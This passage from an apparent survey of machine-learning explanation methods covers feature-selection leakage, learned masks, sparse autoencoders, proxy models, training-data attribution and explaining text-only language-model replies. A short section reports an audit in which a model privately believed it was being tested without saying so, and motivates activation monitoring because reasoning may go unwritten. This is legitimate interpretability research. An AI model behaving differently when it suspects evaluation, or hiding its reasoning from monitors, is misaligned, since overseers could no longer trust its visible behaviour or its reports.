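INVASE's result is close to the 50% that Ellinson and colleagues predict when a pair of networks uses 0 to encode one of two equally common cases.

Random draws do not completely rule out leakage, because a predictor could learn to recognize unrealistic combinations of values. This did not happen in tests with strongly correlated artificial features, where Hide&Seek still selected the switch more than 99% of the time. It was less precise on real credit-card records with artificial labels, where 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant in the three settings with a switch.

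The networks in these tests learned from labels in the data. To explain a target model, the user would have to train them on its outputs instead.

### Does REAL-X still leak?

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) found in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* that REAL-X leaks, although Ellinson and colleagues list it as free of leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues built a small problem with ten yes-or-no features and estimated the lowest error that any method could reach without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all had errors below that limit, which is possible only if their selections carry extra information.

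The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Ellinson and colleagues checked whether a method selected one important feature. Oosterhuis and colleagues applied a stricter condition, that the probability of selecting a set of features can depend only on the values of those features.

An example from Puli and colleagues shows that encoding can still occur when the predictor is fixed. Three features a, b and c are coin flips. The output matches a 90% of the time if c = 1, and matches b 90% of the time if c = 0. A selector limited to one feature does best by using c to choose between a and b. Feature a matches the output 70% of the time overall but 90% of the time when the selector chooses it, because the selector chooses it only when c = 1, and the explanation doesn't show c.

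SUWR, a method from Oosterhuis and colleagues, avoids leakage by revealing features in stages. It bases each choice only on values it has already revealed, and it cannot undo a choice. For the lending decision, it could reveal A first and stop if A = 0, since the lender refuses all those applicants. If A = 1, it would reveal B as well. SUWR must choose the first feature before seeing any values, so it cannot tailor that choice to the applicant. With many features, the repeated steps can also make it slower than other selectors.

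FastSHAP trains its surrogate and explainer separately, so they cannot develop a code in this way. But like LIME, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM, it scores features for one class at a time. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that displaying only the top-scoring features can make that class look too likely. In its hypothetical example, a hospital patient has a 55% chance of readmission, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the explanation drops the word "denies" from "denies chest pain".

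### Learned masks over a model's parts

Matryoshka attribution needs training, activations and gradients. It ranks a language model's internal parts by how much they matter for a task, using pairs of contrasting prompts with different correct answers. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the parts' scores change. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many parts, k, to keep.
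2. Convert the scores sᵢ into mask values αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and c makes the values add up to k.
3. Run the model on one prompt, replacing each part's activation with αᵢ times its own value plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value for the contrasting prompt.
4. Measure how well the model keeps its original answer, and use gradients to adjust the scores.

Arora and colleagues show that a single training step gives, on average, a version of Integrated Gradients. With more steps, the scores can account for how the parts work together.

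Since k changes at every training step, one run produces a ranking that works for any number of parts. The other mask-learning methods that Arora and colleagues tested needed a separate run for each size, which took about 50 times as much compute. On a public benchmark for finding the parts behind a model's behavior, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. That benchmark gives most weight to large sets of parts, so they added a second measure that rewards small ones.

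The ranking describes a task, such as simple arithmetic, so it does not by itself explain why the model gave one particular answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

An explanation method may score features that come from a separately trained model, such as a sparse autoencoder. This network learns to rebuild the original model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these features instead of individual neurons because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

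Sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct activations exactly. When Arora and colleagues scored sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, they scored the reconstruction error separately. Without that score, an explanation would cover only the part of the activations that the autoencoder reconstructed.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this second model may be unnecessary. He attributes much of the apparent confusion in early image networks to fixable design problems, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an improved network are easy to interpret. If his working hypothesis is right, researchers could skip the training and study neurons directly, but they would still need the original network's activations.

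### Turning activations into text

Other trained tools describe activations in words. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) instead trains two copies of the target model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

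This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. It also resembles training a selector and predictor together, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, and they checked their case studies with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

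The Jacobian lens is a lighter option that reads concepts from a layer's activations with a single linear map, computed by averaging gradients over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and learns how to combine them. In their early tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

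Interest in these tools is growing because a model's written reasoning may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to improve monitoring of activations. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain whole networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

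### When the target model changes

LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients need no preparation after the model is updated, because they compute each explanation from the current model. A trained explainer still reflects the model it was trained on, and users can't tell from its output that the model has changed.

Suppose the lender swaps the weights of A and B, so the formula becomes

f = 0.30 + 0.10A + 0.20B + 0.20AB.

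The applicant still scores 0.80 and the reference applicant still scores 0.30, but the Shapley values are now 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. An old FastSHAP explainer would still return 0.30 and 0.20. These add up to 0.50, so a completeness check would not reveal the mistake, but running KernelSHAP on a few applicants would.

When the explained model changes, updating FastSHAP requires collecting the new model's outputs, retraining the surrogate and then retraining the explainer. Updating L2X requires new outputs and a new selector and predictor. Starting from the old networks may shorten training if the model changed only slightly. On Imagenette, fully retraining FastSHAP would take 146 minutes, so KernelSHAP would be faster for a team that explains fewer than 135 images between updates.

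Tools trained on activations also depend on the version of the model they were trained on. Fine-tuning can change what an activation represents, so users have to retest learned masks, sparse autoencoders and text readers, and retrain them if they no longer work. If a new model has layers of a different size, the old tools may not run.

An outsider may not know that the target model has been updated. One precaution is to save the model's outputs for a fixed set of inputs and query it on them again before relying on an old explainer. Any change in the outputs is a reason to retrain the explainer, but this check can miss changes on other inputs.

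## When can a proxy model be explained in place of the real one?

A team may turn to a proxy because it cannot read the target model, cannot afford thousands of queries, or cannot get the gradients it needs. Each problem calls for a different kind of proxy:

- A readable copy, such as a short decision tree, has to give the same outputs as the target.
- A cheaper language model has to react to changes in the input as the target does.
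- A stand-in for training-data attribution has to react to changes in the training data as the target would.

### Readable copies

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published an early copying method, Trepan, in 1996. It explains a neural network by growing a decision tree that imitates it. The tree learns from the network's answers, not from the true labels. If too few training examples reach a branch, Trepan generates more inputs and queries the network on them. The usual measure of success is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same answer.

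A copy can agree with the original model in most cases and still be wrong about a particular person. In the lending example, a lender that approves scores of 0.60 or more refuses six of the eight possible applications. A copy that refused everyone would agree with the lender on those six, or 75%, and be wrong about the two that the lender approves.

Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana and colleagues adapted the idea in 2018 to audit commercial risk scores and called their method "distill-and-compare". The auditor trains two readable models on the same records. One predicts the company's score, and the other predicts what happened later, such as whether the borrower repaid. If A = 1 adds 0.30 to the predicted score but only 0.10 to the predicted chance of repayment, the lender puts more weight on A than the repayment records support.

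Tan and colleagues tried this on several datasets, including ones from Lending Club and from COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The method needs only a file of past scores and outcomes, so an auditor can use it without querying the model. However, like L2X, the copy can wrongly attribute A's effect to C if the two entries always match in the file. The file may also lack information that the company used. Tan and colleagues designed a statistical test for such gaps, and it indicated that the public COMPAS data was probably missing at least one important feature.

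### Explaining a cheaper language model

The usual obstacle to explaining a large language model directly is the price of queries. Liu and colleagues expected explanations of a smaller model to carry over to an expensive one because earlier research had found that different language models often behave alike on similar inputs.

The experiments covered 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, two Llama 3.1 models and seven Qwen 2.5 models. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights. The main tasks were judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and writing short answers to factual questions. Each explanation came from LIME or KernelSHAP and used 1,000 altered copies of the input.

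Liu and colleagues measure an explanation's fidelity by how often its linear model correctly predicts the target model's answers on altered copies of the input. On the sentiment task, LIME explanations made from the 7-billion-weight Qwen model predicted GPT-4o's answers 89% of the time, and those from the 72-billion-weight model did no better. Explanations from the smallest Qwen model were right only 26% of the time, worse than guessing between two answers. The larger Llama model was a poorer proxy than the smaller one, at 81% compared with 87%. A user therefore can't choose a proxy by size alone, and Liu and colleagues add two checks.

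The first is a statistical test that the user runs once for each task. It takes inputs on which the two models give the same answer, explains each input with both models, and calculates

d = q(proxy) − 0.9 × q(target),

where q(proxy) and q(target) are the fidelities of the two explanations. Both fidelities measure agreement with the target's answers. If the average of d is above zero, the proxy's explanations keep at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own. After each new input, the test updates a 99% confidence interval for this average. It accepts the proxy once the whole interval is above zero and rejects it once the whole interval is below. If neither has happened after 50 inputs, it rejects the proxy.

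The other check compares the two models' answers on every input that the user later wants to explain. If the answers match, the user can take the explanation from the proxy, but if they differ, the user has to explain the target directly.

When the one-off test accepted a proxy, it was right 98.9% of the time on average. It wrongly rejected 20% to 24% of good proxies with LIME and about 3% or 4% with KernelSHAP. These rejections do little harm, because small models take little compute to run and the test can reuse the target's stored outputs for several candidates.

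A proxy can pass the 90% threshold and still give poor explanations, because the threshold is relative to the accuracy of the target's own explanations. If LIME applied directly to the target predicts its answers 80% of the time, explanations from a proxy need to predict them only 72% of the time. This matters most for subjects such as chemistry, physics and computer science, where LIME's direct explanations were less accurate than on high-school microeconomics, psychology and world history, where they were more than 90% accurate.

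### How much a proxy saves

Liu and colleagues report a cost saving of 88.2%, after including the costs of the proxy, the one-off test and the inputs on which the models disagreed. The saving varied with the task and the target. For GPT-4o and LIME, it ranged from about 71% on the exam questions, averaged over the accepted proxies at their normal prices, to 93% on the sentiment task with the best proxy running on local hardware. For the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, the average saving on the exam questions was about 45%.

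Whether a proxy saves queries also depends on how many explanations are needed. The one-off test can take up to 50,000 queries to the target (50 inputs with 1,000 altered copies each), as many as explaining 50 inputs directly. A proxy therefore saves queries for someone with hundreds of similar inputs to explain, while a borrower with a single decision would do better to query the target, if possible.

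Liu and colleagues also tested the explanations more directly, by using them to improve prompts and measuring the effect on the target model's performance. In one experiment, they added misleading examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy on the sentiment task fell below 80%. Removing the examples that the proxy's explanations marked as harmful raised accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% removing examples at random.

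In another, they removed the least important examples from a prompt for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. On chemistry questions, they could remove 41% of the examples using the proxy's explanations, compared with 49% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 29% by random removal. The proxy's explanations were useful here, but less so than GPT-4o's own.

All 12 models date from 2024, and the tasks called for answers of a word, a letter or a short phrase. Current models often reason at length before they answer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that small and large models may match less well on tasks that need very strong reasoning. Anyone explaining a newer model has to rerun the test rather than rely on the results for GPT-4o.

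For the tasks with fixed answers, the experiments used gray-box access to GPT-4o, taking its class probabilities from the log-probabilities that OpenAI's service returned. The method could also run on answers alone, but with less detail.

### The same answer for different reasons

The check on each input compares the models' answers, not their reasons. Suppose someone explains the lender's model with the proxy

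f′ = 0.30 + 0.50B.

The proxy gives the applicant 0.80 and the reference applicant 0.30, exactly as the lender's formula does, so it passes the check. But its Shapley values are 0 for A, 0.50 for B and 0 for C, while the correct ones are 0.30, 0.20 and 0. The proxy's values still satisfy completeness, because they add up to 0.50, the difference between the two outputs.

The two models come apart as soon as the application changes:

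| Application | Lender's score | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with A = B = C = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A reset to 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B reset to 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A and B reset to 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An applicant who relied on the proxy would think that A was irrelevant, although losing it would halve the score.

The one-off test can detect this because it also looks at altered inputs. Suppose that both models approve scores of 0.60 or more. The lender approves only the two applications with A = B = 1, while the proxy approves all four with B = 1. An explanation of the proxy therefore predicts the lender's decision correctly on six of the eight applications, for a fidelity of 0.75. A linear fit to the lender's own scores, 0.25 + 0.30A + 0.20B, predicts all eight correctly. For this applicant,

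d = 0.75 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.15,

which counts against the proxy.

But the test averages d over many inputs, so easy cases can hide a failure like this one. Applicants with B = 0 are refused by both models, and resetting more of their entries to 0 never changes that. Both explanations predict those refusals perfectly, so d = 1 − 0.9 = 0.10. If the models agree on a group in which one applicant in ten is approved, the average is

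0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.075.

The proxy would probably pass the test, even though it gives the wrong explanation for every approved applicant. Running the test separately on approved and refused applicants would expose the problem.

A user who wants to be sure about one applicant can also run occlusion on the target, which takes only three more queries here. The first query would show that A matters. For a long prompt, a user could occlude just the few passages that the explanation ranks highest and lowest.

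All of these checks require querying the target, and the one-off test requires thousands of queries. Someone who cannot query the target on altered inputs can still explain a proxy, but cannot tell a good proxy from f′.

### What training-data attribution needs

A proxy is used differently when the question is which training examples led to an output. For example, a very simple lending model might give everyone the average outcome of three past loans, two repaid (1) and one not (0), for a score of 0.667. Retraining without the unpaid loan would give 1.00, so that loan lowers the score by 0.333.

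Influence functions estimate such changes without retraining. The estimated change in the output f for a case z when training example i is removed is

(1/n) × ∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ.

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇f(z) is the gradient of the output with respect to the model's weights. ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss, or error, on example i. H describes how the slope of the average loss changes as the weights change. The simple lender has only one weight, the average. With a squared-error loss of ½(average − outcome)², both ∇f and H are 1, and ∇Lᵢ for the unpaid loan is 0.667 − 0 = 0.667. The estimate is 0.667 / 3 = 0.222, while the true change is 0.333. With 1,000 loans, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

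Neural networks are harder because H has a row and a column for each of their millions of weights, and because the approximation behind the formula can be poor for them. TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, designed for large models, makes the calculation manageable in five steps:

1. Treat the trained network as a linear function of its weights, so that each example is described by its gradient.
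2. Compress each gradient with a random projection, which greatly shortens the list of numbers but roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. Score the training examples with a formula for logistic regression, a simple model whose response to removing an example is well understood.
4. Repeat this for several models trained on random parts of the data, and average the results.
5. Shrink the scores toward zero and set the smallest ones to zero, since an output usually depends on few training examples.

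Datamodels use no gradients, but the user must train thousands of models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for the case being explained. The user then fits a linear regression that predicts the output based on which examples the subset included. Each example's coefficient is its score.

Researchers often compare these methods by the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They train new models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A value of 1 means that the scores put the outputs in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they contain no useful information. Park and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10:

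| Method | What it needs | Models trained | Minutes on one graphics processor | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Gradients and training data | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| Datamodels | Training data and the means to retrain | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| Influence functions | Gradients and training data | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK if the user trains many more models. Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 models on this dataset. The version of influence functions in the table used gradients from only the network's last layer, because including more layers made the calculation fail.

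Even the best value in the table is far from 1. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) attributes such low scores partly to the methods and partly to randomness in training, since training twice on the same data can produce different models.

### Choosing a stand-in for training-data attribution

An outsider who has the training data but not the model can train a proxy on that data and run TRAK on the proxy. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tested this with image, music and text models. In the image experiment, the target was ResNet-9, a small network trained on 5,000 pictures to tell cats from dogs. The researchers calculated TRAK scores on nine proxies and checked how well the scores predicted the outputs of 50 retrained copies of the target.

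Most proxies were trained in two ways. One used only the training data. The other, called distillation, also trained the proxy to match the target's output probabilities, which requires gray-box access.

| Proxy for ResNet-9 | Size relative to the target | LDS, training data only | LDS, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | 1.00 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| Wider version | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
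| Smaller version | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Basic network without convolutions | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |

The study concludes that sharing the target's architecture family matters more than having the same size. TinyResNet has less than 2% of the target's weights but was a much better proxy than the plain convolutional network more than three times its size. Similarly, in the text experiment, a shortened version of GPT-2 with two-thirds of its weights scored 0.165 as a proxy for GPT-2, almost the same as the 0.169 scored by a proxy with GPT-2's own architecture.

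Knowing the target's family is useful, but the details of the design can still make a large difference. ResNet-18 shares the target's family name and is about as large as the deeper version of ResNet-9, but its scores were only about a third as good. An outsider who knew only that the target was "a ResNet" could easily have chosen it. In the music experiment, where the target had six layers, a nine-layer proxy scored 0.287 and a three-layer proxy scored 0.448.

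Distillation barely helped, although it brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's. TRAK uses gradients with respect to the weights, and two networks can give similar outputs with very different weights. This is a serious problem for outsiders who can query a model but do not know its architecture, because queries let them copy its outputs but not its gradients. According to the study, attribution is infeasible when the architecture is unknown.

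### How small the stand-in can be

A proxy can be much smaller than the real model if both belong to the same family. Khaddaj and colleagues calculated TRAK scores on ResNets of different widths and used them to predict the outputs of the widest. On ImageNet, using a proxy 1,000 times smaller reduced the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the scores held up until the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller.

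They also trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets to see whether the same data helped or hurt both small and large models. It generally did for models with 57 million and 760 million weights, although the smaller ones took 1/175 as much compute to train. On two tests, some small models did no better than random guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with the large model's across datasets, so even these models can be used to predict which data would help a larger model learn the task.

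How well a proxy stands in for the large model depends on the task. Models with 40 million weights, which took 370 times less compute to train, were poor proxies on two of the six tests, both question-answering tasks. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to choose training data for the large model, the benefit started to shrink once the proxy's training took a quarter of the large model's compute.

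A proxy can do well on these measures without explaining one particular trained model. The LDS uses many retrained models, so it measures how well attribution scores predict what the target's design and training procedure usually produce. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* points out this limitation and reports a result that illustrates it. TRAK scored 0.161 on a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the dataset in question and 0.182 on the original GPT-2, which had not been trained on that dataset. Attribution scores from a proxy can help a developer choose data, but they are weak evidence that a certain past loan led the lender's current model to refuse a certain applicant.

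The study also assumes that the outsider has all of the target's training data, which no proxy can supply.

### Attribution without gradients or a proxy

Customers who can fine-tune a supplier's model can make altered versions of the target itself. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes many copies of the model, each on a random part of the training data, and records every copy's loss on each training example and on the output to be explained. A training example gets a high score if its loss and the output's loss rise and fall together across the copies. For instance, losses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on a training example and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on the output have a covariance of 0.04. If the output losses were in the opposite order, the covariance would be −0.04.

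With full access to the model, DAUNCE had a higher LDS than TRAK on CIFAR-10 and was about level with a newer version of influence functions. Pan and colleagues also applied a simplified version to OpenAI's GPT models through the company's service. They call this black-box attribution because it uses no gradients or weights. It is not black-box by the test in the comparison table, because the user needs a fine-tuning service and the losses as well as queries. It can score only examples that the user has, so it cannot score the private data that OpenAI used to train its models.

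A shortcut that takes less compute is to search the training data for text that resembles the output, which needs no access to the model. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Some used gradients or the model's activations, while others compared wording or used a separate model to compare meaning. The rankings from gradients were almost uncorrelated with those from comparisons of meaning. Different types of method often disagreed even about which of two training examples mattered more. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that one type is not a reliable substitute for another.

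Word matching can still find the source of a fact. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compared word matching with their own method, which needs the model's weights, gradients and training data. They trained the model for one more step on each method's top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the original output changed. For text about facts from Wikipedia, the top example from word matching changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for their method. For literary text, where the influence was mostly stylistic, the top 20 examples from word matching changed it by 104%, compared with 471% for their method. A search for similar wording may therefore be enough to trace a copied fact, but it can miss training examples that shaped the output without sharing its words.

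## What can be explained when the model returns only text?

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear model to the numbers that the target model returns for altered inputs, so they have nothing to fit when a language model returns only text. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a chatbot that reads each application and writes the applicant a letter. Deleting the sentence about income from an application may change the letter, but these methods can't measure that change without a number for each letter.

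The letter may also change when the application stays the same. Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so a user who runs the same prompt twice can get an approval and then a refusal. One new letter after a deletion is therefore not enough to tell whether the deletion caused the change.

For a yes-or-no decision, the user can generate several letters for each version of the application, count each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0, and average the scores to estimate the probability of approval. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP can then work with this estimate. Summaries and medical advice contain no single decision to count, so the user needs another way to score them.

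### Turning a reply into a number

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared six scores. Its method, MExGen, records the model's reply to the full prompt, removes parts of the prompt, and measures how much of the original reply remains.

| Score | What it measures | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Sim | How close the embeddings of the two replies are | Black-box |
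| BERTScore | How well the tokens of the two replies match in meaning | Black-box |
| BARTScore | How probable a second model finds the original reply after reading the new one | Black-box |
| SUMM | The same, with a summarization model | Black-box |
| Log NLI | How strongly each reply implies the other | Black-box |
| Log Prob | How probable the target itself finds the original reply after reading the altered prompt | Gray-box |

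The black-box scores all use a second model, but only to compare the target's replies, not as a proxy.

Log Prob needs no new reply. It averages the log-probabilities that the target gives to the ℓ tokens of the original reply y when it reads the altered prompt x:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Suppose the original reply has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and deleting the income sentence lowers the first to 0.3. The average log-probability falls from −0.16 to −0.71, so occlusion gives that sentence a score of 0.55.

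Both kinds of score can mislead. "Your loan is approved" and "Your loan is not approved" differ by one word, so a similarity score may stay high after the decision has reversed. An entailment model, which Log NLI uses, is better suited to catching the contradiction. Rezaee and colleagues point out that Log Prob has the opposite weakness. If the altered prompt leads the model to make the same point in different words, the probability of the original words drops sharply.

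The choice of score affects the explanation. On news summaries written by DistilBART, a small summarization model, the five black-box scores produced fairly similar rankings of an article's parts, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.95. Their correlations with Log Prob were only 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend Log Prob where it is available, because its explanations did well whichever score they used for evaluation. BERTScore came closest to Log Prob among the black-box scores.

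Machine-learning practitioners did not share that preference. In a survey of 88, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations described the model's behavior better, and 35% chose Log Prob. The participants were judging how convincing the highlighted passages looked, so their answers are weak evidence of which explanation was more faithful.

### Explaining long prompts

A news article has hundreds of words, and each altered copy requires the model to write a new reply. MExGen saves queries by scoring whole sentences first and splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. It also uses about five to ten copies for each part of the text, fewer than standard LIME, and removes only two or three parts from each copy.

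For the larger models in the experiments, MExGen scored sentences by occlusion and then used as many altered copies as the article had phrases. An article with 20 sentences and 100 phrases would take 21 queries for the sentences and 100 for the phrases.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the explanations by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how far the score fell. With the same number of queries or slightly fewer, MExGen beat a version of SHAP designed for long text on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 answering questions about short passages, the best version of MExGen scored 57.0, compared with 38.5 for SHAP. Plain occlusion scored 54.9 when it divided the text the way MExGen does, so most of the improvement did not depend on a sophisticated way of combining the queries.

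### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists an option that returns the log-probability of each token in a reply, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. These are enough to score a one-word decision. For example, if the altered application produces "refused" with a probability of 0.90 and "approved" appears among the alternatives at 0.08, the user can take 0.08 as the score.

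An interface that reports probabilities only for the text it has just generated does not provide enough information to calculate Log Prob for a letter. Log Prob requires the probability of the original wording, but once the new letter departs from the original, every later probability depends on the new wording. A list of 20 alternative tokens may also omit the one the user needs, because deleting part of the prompt can make the original letter very unlikely.

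A supplier could solve this by returning probabilities for text that the user provides. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could use Log Prob with IBM's Granite 3.3 because the service they used returned log-probabilities for the input tokens.

Reasoning models, which generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, often return even less:

- In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, although GPT-5.1 still returned some.
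- Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists log-probabilities and temperature among the options that reasoning models do not support. Temperature controls how random the replies are.
- EvoLink, a reseller, reports that GPT-6 Astra rejects both options in both of OpenAI's interfaces. Its reference page, *GPT 全模型接口*, adds that users cannot turn off this model's reasoning.

Jiri_Podivin described a similar error from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. The reply confirmed that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support log-probabilities, but did not cover Google's own interface.

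Support for log-probabilities differs from model to model, so gray-box methods that worked on GPT-4o in 2024 may fail on a newer, more capable OpenAI model. The quickest check is to send one request for log-probabilities and see whether the service returns an error.

OpenAI's interfaces can also return a short summary of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes. The summary is text, so it doesn't provide a number for LIME to use.

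| What the customer gets | Available from OpenAI? | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP with a black-box score; word swaps; trained text explainers; asking the model for its reasons |
| Log-probabilities of the reply just generated | On some models | A precise score for one-word answers |
| Log-probability of a reply the customer supplies | Not listed for chat completions | Log Prob for replies of any length |
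| Control of temperature | On some models | Less random replies, so fewer repeats |
| A summary of the reasoning | On reasoning models | Reading the model's stated reasons |

None of these options reveals gradients, activations or weights, so the white-box methods remain unavailable.

### How many repeats does sampling noise require?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided random variation by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has one reply to score. Greedy decoding can hide real effects. If deleting part of the prompt lowers the probability of "approved" from 0.9 to 0.6, the reply is still "approved".

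Greedy decoding also requires setting the temperature, which some interfaces don't allow. OpenAI offered a "seed" setting that made repeated requests more likely to give the same reply but didn't guarantee it. The company now marks the setting as deprecated.

The alternative is to sample many replies and compare them as groups. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, do this for each token in a prompt:

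1. Replace the token with one of its nearest neighbors, meaning a token with a similar embedding.
2. Generate a set of replies to the original prompt and another set to the changed prompt.
3. Turn every reply into an embedding, and calculate how far apart the two sets are.
4. Calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the swap had no effect.
5. Average the results over several neighbors, and over every place where the token appears.

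For the third step, they use the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the first set) − (average distance within the second set)

Subtracting the distances within each set removes the variation that would occur without any swap, so E is 0 if the swap has no effect. Suppose the lender's chatbot approves an application in 80% of its letters before a swap and 50% after it. The distance between two letters is 0 if their decisions match and 1 if they differ. The average distance is then 0.50 between the sets, 0.32 within the first and 0.50 within the second, so E = 2 × 0.50 − 0.32 − 0.50 = 0.18.

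With only a few letters, chance can easily produce or hide such a difference. For n letters in each set, the standard error of the difference between the two approval rates is

√[(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n].

With ten letters per set, the standard error is 0.20, which is large compared with the true difference of 0.30. Reducing it to half of the difference or less takes 19 letters per set. If the swap lowered approvals only from 80% to 70%, it would take 148, so small effects are expensive to measure even when each reply costs little.

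Rauba and colleagues saw the same problem. They ranked the tokens in three prompts by their effect on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation fluctuated when they sampled few replies and stabilized as they sampled more.

The number of replies needed grows quickly because the method tests every token. A prompt with 50 different tokens and three neighbors for each has 151 versions, including the original, so 20 replies per version makes 3,020 replies. OpenAI's chat interface can return up to 128 replies to one request, but OpenAI charges for every token in them.

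Testing many tokens also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 50 tokens with no effect would yield two or three "significant" results on average. In an example with a clinical prompt, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues take as confirmation that the model is stable. But a high p-value can also mean that the sample was too small, so it does not establish stability without a calculation of how large an effect the test could have detected.

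LIME and KernelSHAP fit each regression to all the altered copies, so much of the noise averages out. The user can therefore use extra queries to test new copies instead of repeating old ones.

Swapping a token for its neighbor also measures less than deleting it, because the score is closer to a gradient than to the token's full contribution. If "salary" replaces "income" and the letters stay the same, the chatbot may still depend heavily on that part of the application.

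### Training an explainer on text alone

Running thousands of queries for each prompt is impractical for a company that wants to explain every letter it sends. Rezaee and colleagues avoid this by training an explainer that learns from a proxy.

The proxy gives each prompt and reply a number called the energy, which should be low if they fit together. Training compares a real pair with several false ones:

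loss = −log[h(real) / (h(real) + Σ h(false))], where h = exp(−energy / τ)

The loss falls as the real pair's energy drops below that of the false pairs, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in energy affect the loss. Most of the weight goes to false pairs that combine part of one prompt with part of the reply to another, which teaches the proxy which sentences are connected. The rest goes to false pairs with replies by people or another language model, which teaches the proxy the target's style.

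The explainer reads a prompt, its reply and the reply sentence that the user wants to explain. It gives each prompt sentence a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts those values to make this quantity small:

energy of the selected sentences with the reply sentence − energy of the remaining sentences with it + a penalty for selecting many sentences

A good selection includes the sentences that fit the reply sentence well and omits those that do not. If the reply is a letter that says "We approved your loan because of your steady income," the explainer should select the sentence about income and omit the one about how the applicant prefers to be contacted.

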